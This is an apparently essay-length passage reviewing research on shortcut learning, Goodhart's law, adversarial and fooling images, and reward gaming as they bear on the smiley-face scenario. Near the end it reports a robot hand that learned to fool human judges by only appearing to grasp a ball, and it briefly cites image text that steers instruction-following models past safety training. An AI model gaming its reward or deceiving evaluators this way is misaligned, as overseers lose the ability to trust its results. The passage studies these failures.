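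Despite the shortcut, the original network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone (0.725 and 0.756). But someone who had tested it only on the hospitals that supplied its training data would have thought it much better than it was.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Several teams reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays, but many had trained them on positive examples from one collection and negative examples from another, so any difference between the collections matched the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks this way, and the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

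To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues took an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without, and swapped the small markers that show left and right. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and cut them by a factor of nearly 300 for the infected one. Swapping other patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the COVID-19-positive collection tended to be positioned that way.

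The networks did seem to use some real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They also found that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. For instance, a network can work out a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, so if more men than women have the disease everywhere, a network that partly relies on sex will pass the test at a new hospital.

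The features a network picks up depend heavily on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, searched four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. It reports such differences in a collection put together by computer scientists and none in three that medical professionals had curated. But the search covered only certain kinds of shortcut, and DeGrave and colleagues had found poor generalisation even with X-rays from a single region of Spain.

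### Waterbirds

Hospital data is messy, so researchers also build tests in which they control the shortcut. The best-known is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its pictures show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land.

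After standard training, the network classified every training picture correctly and got 97.3% of new pictures right on average. Sagawa and colleagues also measured its accuracy on each of the four combinations of bird and background. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 60.0%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The two numbers differ so much because the average weights each combination by its share of the training pictures. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of these, so getting them all wrong would lower the average by only about 1.2 percentage points. A network that classified by background alone would get every mismatched picture wrong and still average 95%. The trained network did clearly better than that, so it had learned something about birds, but it also relied heavily on backgrounds.

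Unlike the photographs in the army tank story, these training pictures included conflict cases, so the labels ruled out the rule "waterbirds are the ones on water". The network still learned something close to that rule first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the pictures, average accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 6.7%. With more training the network fitted the exceptions too, but partly in a way that did not carry over to new pictures, as if it had memorised them. The same thing might happen if engineers added a few dozen molecular smiley faces labelled "not a smile" to Hibbard's training set.

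Sagawa and colleagues found similar gaps in two other tasks, one of which uses text instead of pictures.

| Task | Feature that goes along with the label | Rarest combination in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land (56 of 4,795) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair, in photographs of celebrities | Sex | Blond men (1,387 of 162,770) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
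| Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "never" and "nobody" | Sentences that follow and contain such a word (1,521 of 206,175) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Some training methods raise worst-group accuracy considerably, but high accuracy may not hold up when the pictures change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species appeared in the rare Waterbirds combinations, and most of the methods it compared lost a lot of their worst-group accuracy. One that had been among the best dropped by about 35%.

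### Why networks learn the easy feature

In Waterbirds, the background predicted the label slightly less reliably than the bird did, yet the network learned the background first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied this preference in a setting where they knew exactly which feature was simpler.

In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a vehicle underneath. Pictures in one class always showed a 0 and a car, and pictures in the other always showed a 1 and a truck. A network could learn to classify the 50,000 training pictures from the digit, the vehicle or both. The digits are much easier to tell apart, but a network trained on the vehicles alone classified 95.4% of new ones correctly.

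Shah and colleagues trained four standard types of image network on the stacked pictures, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the top or bottom half of each test picture with the same half of another picture chosen at random. Accuracy fell to chance when the digits were replaced, but neither accuracy nor confidence changed when the vehicles were. The networks had learned to recognize the digit and nothing usable about the vehicle. Someone who wanted a truck detector would have ended up with a detector of the digit 1, and could not have discovered this from its confidence scores.

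The digit allowed 100% accuracy and the vehicle slightly less, so the networks may have used the digit because it was the better clue. To test this, Shah and colleagues ran another experiment with artificial data. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes with it. One feature needed a single cut but was only 95% reliable, and the others needed several cuts but were perfectly reliable. The networks used only the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. When Shah and colleagues removed it, the same networks learned the others and reached 100%.

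Networks favour the simpler feature because training changes their settings in whatever direction reduces errors fastest. A feature that needs only one cut gives a consistent direction from the beginning. Once the network uses it to get most examples right, few errors are left to push it towards anything more complicated. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, where the weight on the simple feature ends up larger than the weight on the complex one by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

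The proof and the experiments use artificial or half-artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a "feature", so researchers pick datasets in which the features are obvious. In a photograph of a smiling person, it is much less clear which feature is simplest.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, widened the idea from simplicity to availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. They compared availability with predictivity, which is how often the feature gives the right label. In one test, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was a clue to the label. When the two clues were equally reliable, the network relied more on the larger shape. When the circle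 was large enough, the network relied more on the circle even though the square was the better clue.

Hermann and colleagues also worked out how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer, using some approximations. Let *a* be how strongly the input carries a feature, and let μ be a number that rises with the feature's predictivity. The network then relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 if

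*a*₁μ₁ > *a*₂μ₂.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available as the other. In a purely linear network, availability doesn't cause this bias.

The same pattern appeared in photographs. On Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than a statistically ideal classifier would, and shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks to predict which celebrities people had labelled "attractive", varying how often the attractive faces in the training set were smiling. The more closely smiling followed the label, the more the networks used it as a shortcut, again beyond what the statistics justified.

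Availability and predictivity are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available, by its measure, as it correlates more strongly with the true label. It also describes a network trained on Waterbirds that learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly, so a test that detects only features learned early would miss some shortcuts.

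This preference for simple rules can also be useful. Shah and colleagues note that many researchers use it to explain why networks generalise at all, and it probably helps explain why a network that has seen 992 sums can do others. It is harmful when the simple rule and the intended one give different answers. For a smile recogniser, the simple rule could plausibly be to look for the upturned curve of a mouth, but these experiments do not settle whether a network trained on ordinary faces would classify the curve alone as a smile.

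### An apple labelled "iPod"

The example in this literature most like a painted smile comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from a very large number of captioned pictures and can sort new pictures into categories it wasn't trained on. A user supplies possible descriptions, and CLIP picks the one that best fits the picture.

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that a written word could affect CLIP's classification more than the object it was attached to. For example, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod. The paper also shows a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" printed over it eight times, which CLIP classified as an iPod with 95.5% confidence, compared with 0.2% for "meerkat". The Decoder's *OpenAI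 discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a picture of a poodle that CLIP classified as a piggy bank when it included dollar signs.

It makes sense that CLIP learned to read, because a word visible in a picture often names what the picture shows. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes CLIP's vulnerability to misleading words in images to this training on text. The word is a proxy for the object, as a drawn curve would be for a smile, and it is much easier to produce because it takes only a pen.

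When CLIP labels an apple with a note reading "iPod" stuck to it, its errors are partly due to the labels on offer. Neither "apple" nor "iPod" describes the whole image, and fuller descriptions reduce the errors considerably. CLIP may therefore represent both the apple and the note and still score "iPod" too high. This would matter to someone who planned to use the score as a reward, because a machine would earn the reward whatever else CLIP represented.

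### What large models get wrong in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have since become much more capable than CLIP, but many of them contain a CLIP encoder that turns the picture into numbers for the rest of the model. The written-label weakness has turned out to be common, although The Decoder reported that OpenAI regarded it as peculiar to CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM that tested 99 vision-language models on pictures with misleading words and found that accuracy fell by 26% on average. The benchmark dates from 2025, so the figure doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

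Newer work still finds that written words in a picture can mislead models. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026) locates the parts of CLIP's encoder that respond most to written words and adjusts them without retraining. Doing the same to the encoders of several leading vision-language models made them substantially better at answering questions about pictures with distracting text. This suggests that much of the error arises in the encoder, before the language part of the model processes the question. *QuISE* (2026) lists studies in which text inside an image redirected the behaviour of instruction-following models or got harmful requests past their safety training.

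The best models now get most simple questions right, including ones about pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the test in May and June 2026 from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. By November, the best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt.

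The same five models did less well when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question. On average, they managed this for 86% of the groups of related questions. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

These errors should not all be counted as shortcuts. A model that had learned the wrong concept should give the same wrong answer whenever a question depended on it. But when Kelly and colleagues allowed four attempts, each of the top five models solved every group of questions at least once, which looks more like unreliable perception than a mistaken idea of what steam is. The exam is also poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because its questions were not designed so that two plausible features would lead to different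 answers.

Greater scale alone does not seem to remove shortcuts. *Not What You Asked For* reports that the written-label weakness persists across model sizes and comes from particular components in the later layers of the encoder that pass information about text into the model's overall summary of the picture. In the small networks that Hermann and colleagues tested, adding layers strengthened the bias towards available features.

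More varied data is a more plausible explanation, because a shortcut stops working once the training set contains enough examples in which it gives the wrong answer. Zech and colleagues removed the hospital shortcut by making pneumonia equally common in both hospitals. But variety can also introduce new shortcuts. CLIP's training pictures were far more diverse than those in Waterbirds, yet CLIP learned from them and their captions to classify an apple with the word "iPod" on it as an iPod. The developers of the 2026 models changed size, data and training methods together, so we can't tell from the models' exam scores which of the three mattered most.

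## What happens when a system searches for the input a recogniser scores highest?

The classifiers in the hospital and Waterbirds experiments made mistakes on pictures that somebody else had chosen. A machine rewarded with a recogniser's score can instead compare many possible inputs and produce the one that scores highest. Its behaviour therefore depends on how the recogniser scores the strangest inputs within the machine's reach, and scores on ordinary photographs may be a poor guide to that.

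### Average accuracy and the highest score

Suppose a smile recogniser is right about every photograph of a real face. Among all the candidates, meaning anything the machine could put in front of the camera, one in a million is an odd input that scores higher than all of those photographs. Engineers who tested the recogniser on 10,000 random candidates would have about a 1% chance of meeting an odd one, so they would almost certainly conclude that the recogniser was perfect.

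When a machine looks through random candidates and chooses the highest scorer, its chance of finding an odd input grows with the number of candidates, even though the recogniser's error rate stays at one in a million. The chance is about 0.01% with 100 candidates and about 63% with a million. With a billion, the machine will find about 1,000 odd inputs, and the chance of missing them all is roughly e^−1000, which is effectively zero. Every odd input outscores every face, so the machine will choose an odd input whenever it finds one.

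Rare inputs hardly affect average accuracy, as the Waterbirds results showed, but a search large enough to reach a rare input will select it if it scores highest. While the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario is weak, it has few options, like the searcher with 100 candidates.

Random search is also very inefficient. A neural network's score changes smoothly as the pixels change, so a program can calculate which small adjustment to each pixel would raise the score fastest, make the adjustment, and repeat. This procedure, gradient ascent, can reach inputs that nobody would find by sampling a billion pictures at random. But a search can find odd inputs only if they exist, so the outcome depends partly on whether real recognisers give high scores to such inputs.

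### Goodhart's law: noise and extremes

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. Two of them, called regressional and extremal, can appear whenever someone selects for a high score.

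Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score, so the selected option will usually be worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably not the best player, but is still the best choice if height is all you know.

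Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest kind to beat, since anyone who knows roughly how noisy the measure is can discount the scores to match. Both can be right, because discounting gives a more accurate estimate of the top-scoring input's value but doesn't change which input comes out on top. If noise were the only problem with Hibbard's recogniser, his machine would make people somewhat less happy than its scores implied.

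Extremal Goodhart is the more serious problem for the scenario. Selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, so damage predictions based on the reading will be wrong in the worst storms. They explain that this can happen because the measure was always a simplification that worked well enough over the observed range, or because the world behaves differently beyond some threshold.

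"Upturned curve means smiling person" looks like a simplification of this kind, since it is nearly true of photographs of people. *Embedded Agency* compares the two mechanisms to interpolation and extrapolation, and points out that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden. Nobody can work out from ordinary cases how much to discount an extreme score.

A third mechanism, causal Goodhart, includes setting the measure directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. A machine does much the same when it puts a picture of a smile in front of its own camera.

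### When the error decides the winner

Even noise can be ruinous if it occasionally produces very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a simple model:

score = value + error.

The score combines value, which is what the designers want, with error, which is everything else that affects it. The effect of heavy selection depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks at least as fast as an exponential as *x* grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme errors are uncommon but not negligible.

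A worked example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of it. In one case the error has the same normal distribution, and in the other it follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also symmetrical and single-peaked but has heavy tails. For each search size N, the table gives the score that only one candidate in N exceeds, which is roughly the winner's score, and the average value of candidates with that score.

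| Candidates searched | Score, light-tailed error | Average value | Score, heavy-tailed error | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 million | 6.7 | 3.4 | about 100 | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 8.5 | 4.2 | about 1,000 | 0.004 |

If the error is light-tailed, the highest-scoring candidate gets better as the search gets larger, although half of its score is always error. A value of 4.2 plus an error of 4.2 is much more likely than an error of 8.5 alone, so a high score is still good evidence of high value. If the error is heavy-tailed, an enormous score is most likely due to one enormous error, so it is almost no evidence of value. The highest-scoring of a billion candidates is then hardly better than one picked at random, and worse than the highest-scoring of 100.

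Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, the expected value of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is independent of value and has a light enough tail, and value has no upper limit, expected value rises without limit.

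"Catastrophic" here means that the search achieved nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. The smiley face scenario is an example of the strong form because the machine uses up the matter that people need to live.

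The hopeful result assumes that error and value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. They found that two openly available reward models for text seemed to have light tails, yet other researchers had already seen results get worse when reward models were over-optimised. They think this probably happened because error and value are related.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. Suppose value again has a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with a value between −1 and 1 get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the recogniser scores all other candidates exactly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. But mediocre candidates with large positive errors reach high scores much more often than excellent candidates do. Nearly all of the top scorers are therefore mediocre, and their value cannot exceed 1 however long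 the search goes on. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) aims to formalise the different strengths of the law without assuming independence.

A smile recogniser is probably more like this last example than the table. Its errors are likely to fall mostly on inputs unlike its training photographs, and those inputs have little or no value to anyone. Its score usually lies between 0 and 1, which rules out enormous errors. But when the score has a ceiling, many inputs can come close to the maximum, and the machine will then select among them by how easy they are to produce, or by chance. The outcome depends on what those inputs are and how many show people smiling.

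### Adversarial examples and fooling images

More than a decade ago, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier misclassify a picture. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published images that a network confidently assigned to particular classes, though people could not recognise them as anything.

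These fooling images are closer to the smiley face problem than adversarial examples are. An adversarial example stays near a real photograph, so it mainly shows that a boundary lies in the wrong place. A fooling image can be anything, and a machine optimising only for the score would have the same freedom.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much of the space of possible pictures a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". They started from random noise and used gradient ascent to raise the network's score for "cat", keeping pixel values within the valid range, until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in.

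The pictures were the same size as those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Each consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 or 20 of these directions, depending on how this was measured. The pictures that a standard network confidently called cats varied in about 3,060, and some of them look like noise to a person. For a standard network trained on larger photographs, the pictures it confidently assigned to a class varied in over 130,000 of 150,528 directions.

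Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, even though it had learned from far more varied data. Ordinary photographs of a cat typically score about 0.3 for how well they match a phrase like "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Gradient ascent produced pictures that scored at least 0.6. Pictures optimised to match "a photo of a bedroom" varied in as many directions as pictures optimised to match a meaningless string of letters.

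These results suggest that there are many odd inputs like those in the search example. They also help explain adversarial examples. If the pictures that a network classes as cats fill almost the entire space, every other picture is close to one of them. In a simplified geometric model, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the average squared distance from a random picture to the "cat" region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. The squared distance between two random pictures is about 512.

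These numbers make the comparison with people look more exact than it is. Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs of cats, but people would also accept drawings of cats, cats in odd colours, and cat photographs with added speckles. The set of pictures that people would call cats must therefore vary in more than 20 directions, and nobody in this study measured it. The noise images are still failures, since no person would call them cats.

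They also suggest that Yudkowsky's prediction was too specific. For a standard recogniser, the easiest high-scoring object to make might well be a patch of meaningless texture that looks nothing like a smile. An onlooker would spot that mistake more easily, but it would be just as bad for anyone whose happiness the machine was supposed to increase.

### Does adversarial training fix the problem?

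The main defence is adversarial training, in which a program keeps searching for small changes to the training pictures that would make the network misclassify them, and the network learns from the altered pictures with their correct labels.

Besides protecting a network against small changes to its input, adversarial training can make its scores depend more on features people recognise. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites earlier findings that the adjustments which raise a robust classifier's score line up well with what people see as features of the class. Following these adjustments should therefore make a picture look more like a cat to a person too, and the paper uses robust classifiers to steer image generators for this reason. Other studies have found that images optimised against adversarially trained networks also have predictable effects on human viewers. Some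 learned recognisers therefore have high-scoring inputs that resemble the intended concept, which is evidence against the idea that a search always ends in something alien.

Adversarial training has so far only partly worked, though, even by its own standard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with networks trained in the ordinary way. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. Its accuracy fell to 75.28% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 parts in 255, or about 3%. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the 30 robust networks averaged 46.69% under attack, even though the attacker could make changes only half as big.

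These percentages are upper limits, because an attack that nobody has thought of might succeed where the standard ones fail. They also cover only pictures very close to ordinary photographs, and a machine that can build anything would not have to stay within 3% of one.

Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 networks of differing robustness. As they had predicted, the more robust networks confidently accepted a narrower range of pictures, but even the most robust accepted a far wider range than that of real photographs. The accepted pictures began to match human perception only in the most robust networks, and only for the few classes with the narrowest range. Salvatore and colleagues also note that robust networks usually give about 60% to 70% probability to photographs they classify correctly, so a picture that gets more than 90% scores higher than a typical real photograph.

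*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) directly compared robust networks with people. The study used eight classes, including lions, golden retrievers, container ships and garbage trucks, and four strong robust networks trained on ImageNet. For each pair of networks and each pair of classes, a search program looked for a picture that one network would confidently put in the first class and the other in the second.

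To avoid producing noise, the program adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, which generates realistic images, instead of changing pixels directly. Each run tried 22 pictures at a time for at most 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 pictures. This is a small search for a computer, and a few runs for each combination almost always found enough disagreements. Sixty people then looked at the resulting 1,008 pictures and chose between the two classes.

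On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each network agreed with individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The four percentages had to average about 50%, because a person who chooses one of the two classes agrees with exactly one of the two networks. It is more informative that no network did clearly better than the others and that people mostly agreed among themselves. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. For most of the pictures, then, one of the two robust networks was clearly wrong by human standards.

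Another comparison avoids this difficulty. Reznik and colleagues showed the same pictures to 17 other robust networks that were not used in the search. On average, these agreed with a given participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks evidently share much with human perception, and some of their mistakes are peculiar to one network. If a recogniser were used as a reward, the machine could exploit both the mistakes peculiar to that recogniser and those it shares with other networks, because it would be searching for inputs that fool that particular recogniser.

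Restricting the search to BigGAN's output made the pictures recognisable, but the networks' classifications were still unreliable. In an earlier study on simpler pictures, Golan and colleagues searched pixel by pixel for images that two robust networks would classify differently, and the results were often unrecognisable. Robustness may therefore sometimes lead a search towards something smile-like, but these experiments give no reason to expect the highest-scoring image to show an actual smiling person.

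### The "faciest" possible face

Modern image generators produce very convincing human faces, and people have disagreed about whether this counts against Yudkowsky. In a related argument, he claimed that human values are fragile. He thought that if you described them but left out boredom, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Katja Grace (2022) of the research project AI Impacts replied in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that someone could call human faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But machines that learn from examples do generate faces with noses, and hardly any of the faces on a website of computer-generated people were obviously malformed.

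In the online argument that followed, one critic replied that machines can learn what faces are, but that the most face-like image a system could find would not look human. Others thought this misunderstood the technology, and that the most face-like image would be an ordinary face. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and during training most lists have values fairly close to zero. Setting them all to zero produces the most typical case. One participant did this with a well-known generator and got an ordinary face.

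Each side had a different procedure in mind. The generator learns which pictures are common, and setting its inputs to zero is a way to get a typical one. A classifier learns a boundary between faces and other things, and maximising its score means searching for whatever lies furthest on the "face" side, however uncommon it is. The critics compared this to writing an excellent essay, which requires judging quality reliably and isn't helped by producing the most typical essay. One of them predicted that maximising a face classifier would produce something very strange, but admitted not having tried it. The noise images that Salvatore and colleagues obtained for "cat" make the prediction plausible for standard classifiers, although their experiments did not include faces.

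Grace's defenders also argued that a classifier can steer a generator towards the desired kind of picture while the generator keeps it realistic. An AI system could perhaps plan in the same way, by generating plausible plans and favouring the ones with better predicted results. The critics answered that this only works by accepting a lower score in return for a more typical result. This is a small loss for faces, which are common in the training pictures. But people want powerful machines partly to do things nobody has done before, and a rule that favours typical plans would get in the way. One critic also predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces could not be steered into producing good faces.

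The BigGAN experiment bears on both claims. The generator kept the search away from noise, as Grace's side would expect, but the search could still exploit the classifiers' mistakes within the range of pictures that BigGAN can make. The pictures were not typical, though. The program could blend two classes in the generator's instructions, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not necessarily look natural. A system that sampled typical pictures would have found far fewer conflicts.

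Yudkowsky's scenario assumes a machine that maximises its reward, and nothing in that reward favours familiar things. A generator's ability to draw ordinary faces is therefore weak evidence against the scenario. Likewise, fooling images are weak evidence that a machine that only imitates typical human behaviour would fail in the same way.

Hibbard's proposal falls between the two, but much nearer to maximisation. Reinforcement strengthens only behaviour the machine has tried, so a machine that tried mostly ordinary things might never find a high-scoring fake. But Hibbard also wanted predictions of future happiness to serve as values, and these would let the machine compare outcomes it had never produced. The better it became at predicting and planning, the larger its search would be, unless its designers limited how hard it could optimise.

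## Have learned rewards been gamed in practice?

Nobody has built the machine Hibbard described, but two research groups have trained small systems using people's facial expressions. Both systems improved, and neither group reported any gaming. The clearest evidence that systems game learned rewards comes from language models.

### Training on faces

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) simulated the difficulty people with artificial arms have in getting the hand to use the grip they want. While a user watched, a program had to choose a grip that matched an object's width and then move forward to grasp it. When the user disliked what the program was doing, they pressed a button that gave it a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start. Otherwise the reward was 0.

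The reward came only from the button. A webcam tracked 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the program learned to predict future reward from their positions. Veeriah and colleagues compared it with a program that received the same button presses but had information about the grip and the object instead of the face.

The hardest test used a new object in each of 15 attempts. The user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times per run with the face-reading program and 623.6 times with the other one. The face-reading program learned to switch between grips until the user looked pleased, and only then to move forward. With only two grips available, the other program did better, because a few button presses were enough to teach it the right ones.

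All of this comes from one practised user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible. The program had little opportunity to game the reward. It could affect the user's face only by switching grips and moving, and the user could press the button if it misread an expression. In Hibbard's proposal the reading of the face is itself the reward, so there would be no button to correct it.

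In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) came closer to Hibbard's idea by using a trained classifier of facial expressions to supply the objective. They shared his hope, arguing that a system motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests.

The researchers started with Sketch RNN, a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a simple drawing, such as a cat or a crab. They showed 334 of its sketches to 28 people, recorded their faces with a webcam, and used an existing neural network to measure how amused, contented, sad or focused each person looked. They then trained a second network to predict these reactions from the 128 numbers, and a third to adjust the numbers to improve the predicted reaction. The adjustments therefore optimized one network's prediction of another network's reading of a face, rather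 than whether anyone liked the drawing.

People liked the new drawings better. In a blind test with 76 users, the adjusted sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the originals. In another, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and chose the adjusted version 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times. The adjusted cats tended to have larger, smiling faces with whiskers. The program had been trained on smiles and learned to draw them, but it did so for the harmless reason that people enjoyed them.

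Jaques and colleagues had checked beforehand that facial expressions were related to sketch quality. In a pilot study with 7 users and 30 sketches, contentment and amusement correlated with people's ratings at 0.58 and 0.55, while sadness and concentration correlated negatively. But the match was far from perfect. Some users smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings or at their own faces on the webcam feed, and one smiled broadly at a scribble.

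These are conflict cases, although the expression classifier was right each time. The people were smiling, but not because the drawing was good. The system could not exploit this because it could only make small changes to sketches. If it could have chosen what appeared on the screen, showing users their own faces might have scored well.

### Learning from human comparisons

Most developers now ask people for their judgements directly instead of reading their faces. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to do this for video games and simulated robots, and the same approach later became a standard part of training language models. Three processes run at the same time:

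1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of video clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The third process needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If *A* and *B* are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

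e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*).

Two clips with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A clip that is one point ahead has a 73% chance, and one two points ahead has an 88% chance. Chess ratings also convert a difference in points into a probability of winning. Training changes the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

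People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's behaviour. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

This is very close to Hibbard's 2001 plan. The main difference is that the recogniser keeps learning, as Hibbard wanted from 2004. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. If the policy finds something that the reward model overrates, a person soon sees clips of it and can reject them.

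That safeguard fails when the person cannot see what is wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions the best-known example, which OpenAI published in a blog post about the 2017 work. A simulated robot hand was supposed to learn from human feedback to grasp a ball, but it learned only to look as if it was grasping it. The human judges saw only short videos, and in a flat picture a hand between the camera and the ball can look just like a hand closed around the ball.

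Like Yudkowsky's machine, the robot hand found something easier than the real task that earned the same approval. But in the smiley face scenario, the recogniser generalises badly from correct labels. Here the labels were wrong, so a reward model that scored the fake grasp highly would have fitted them accurately. More comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the mistake, while a second camera angle would probably have exposed it. A molecular smiley face is easier to spot as a fake, since anyone who looked at it would know that it wasn't a happy person. The robot hand didn't need superhuman abilities to fool its judges, because it only had to find a position that they couldn't tell apart from success.

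### How far can a system optimise against a reward model?

Gao and colleagues set out to measure how much optimisation a reward model can take before the results get worse. Human judges would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (internal settings) instead, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

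They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases they used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

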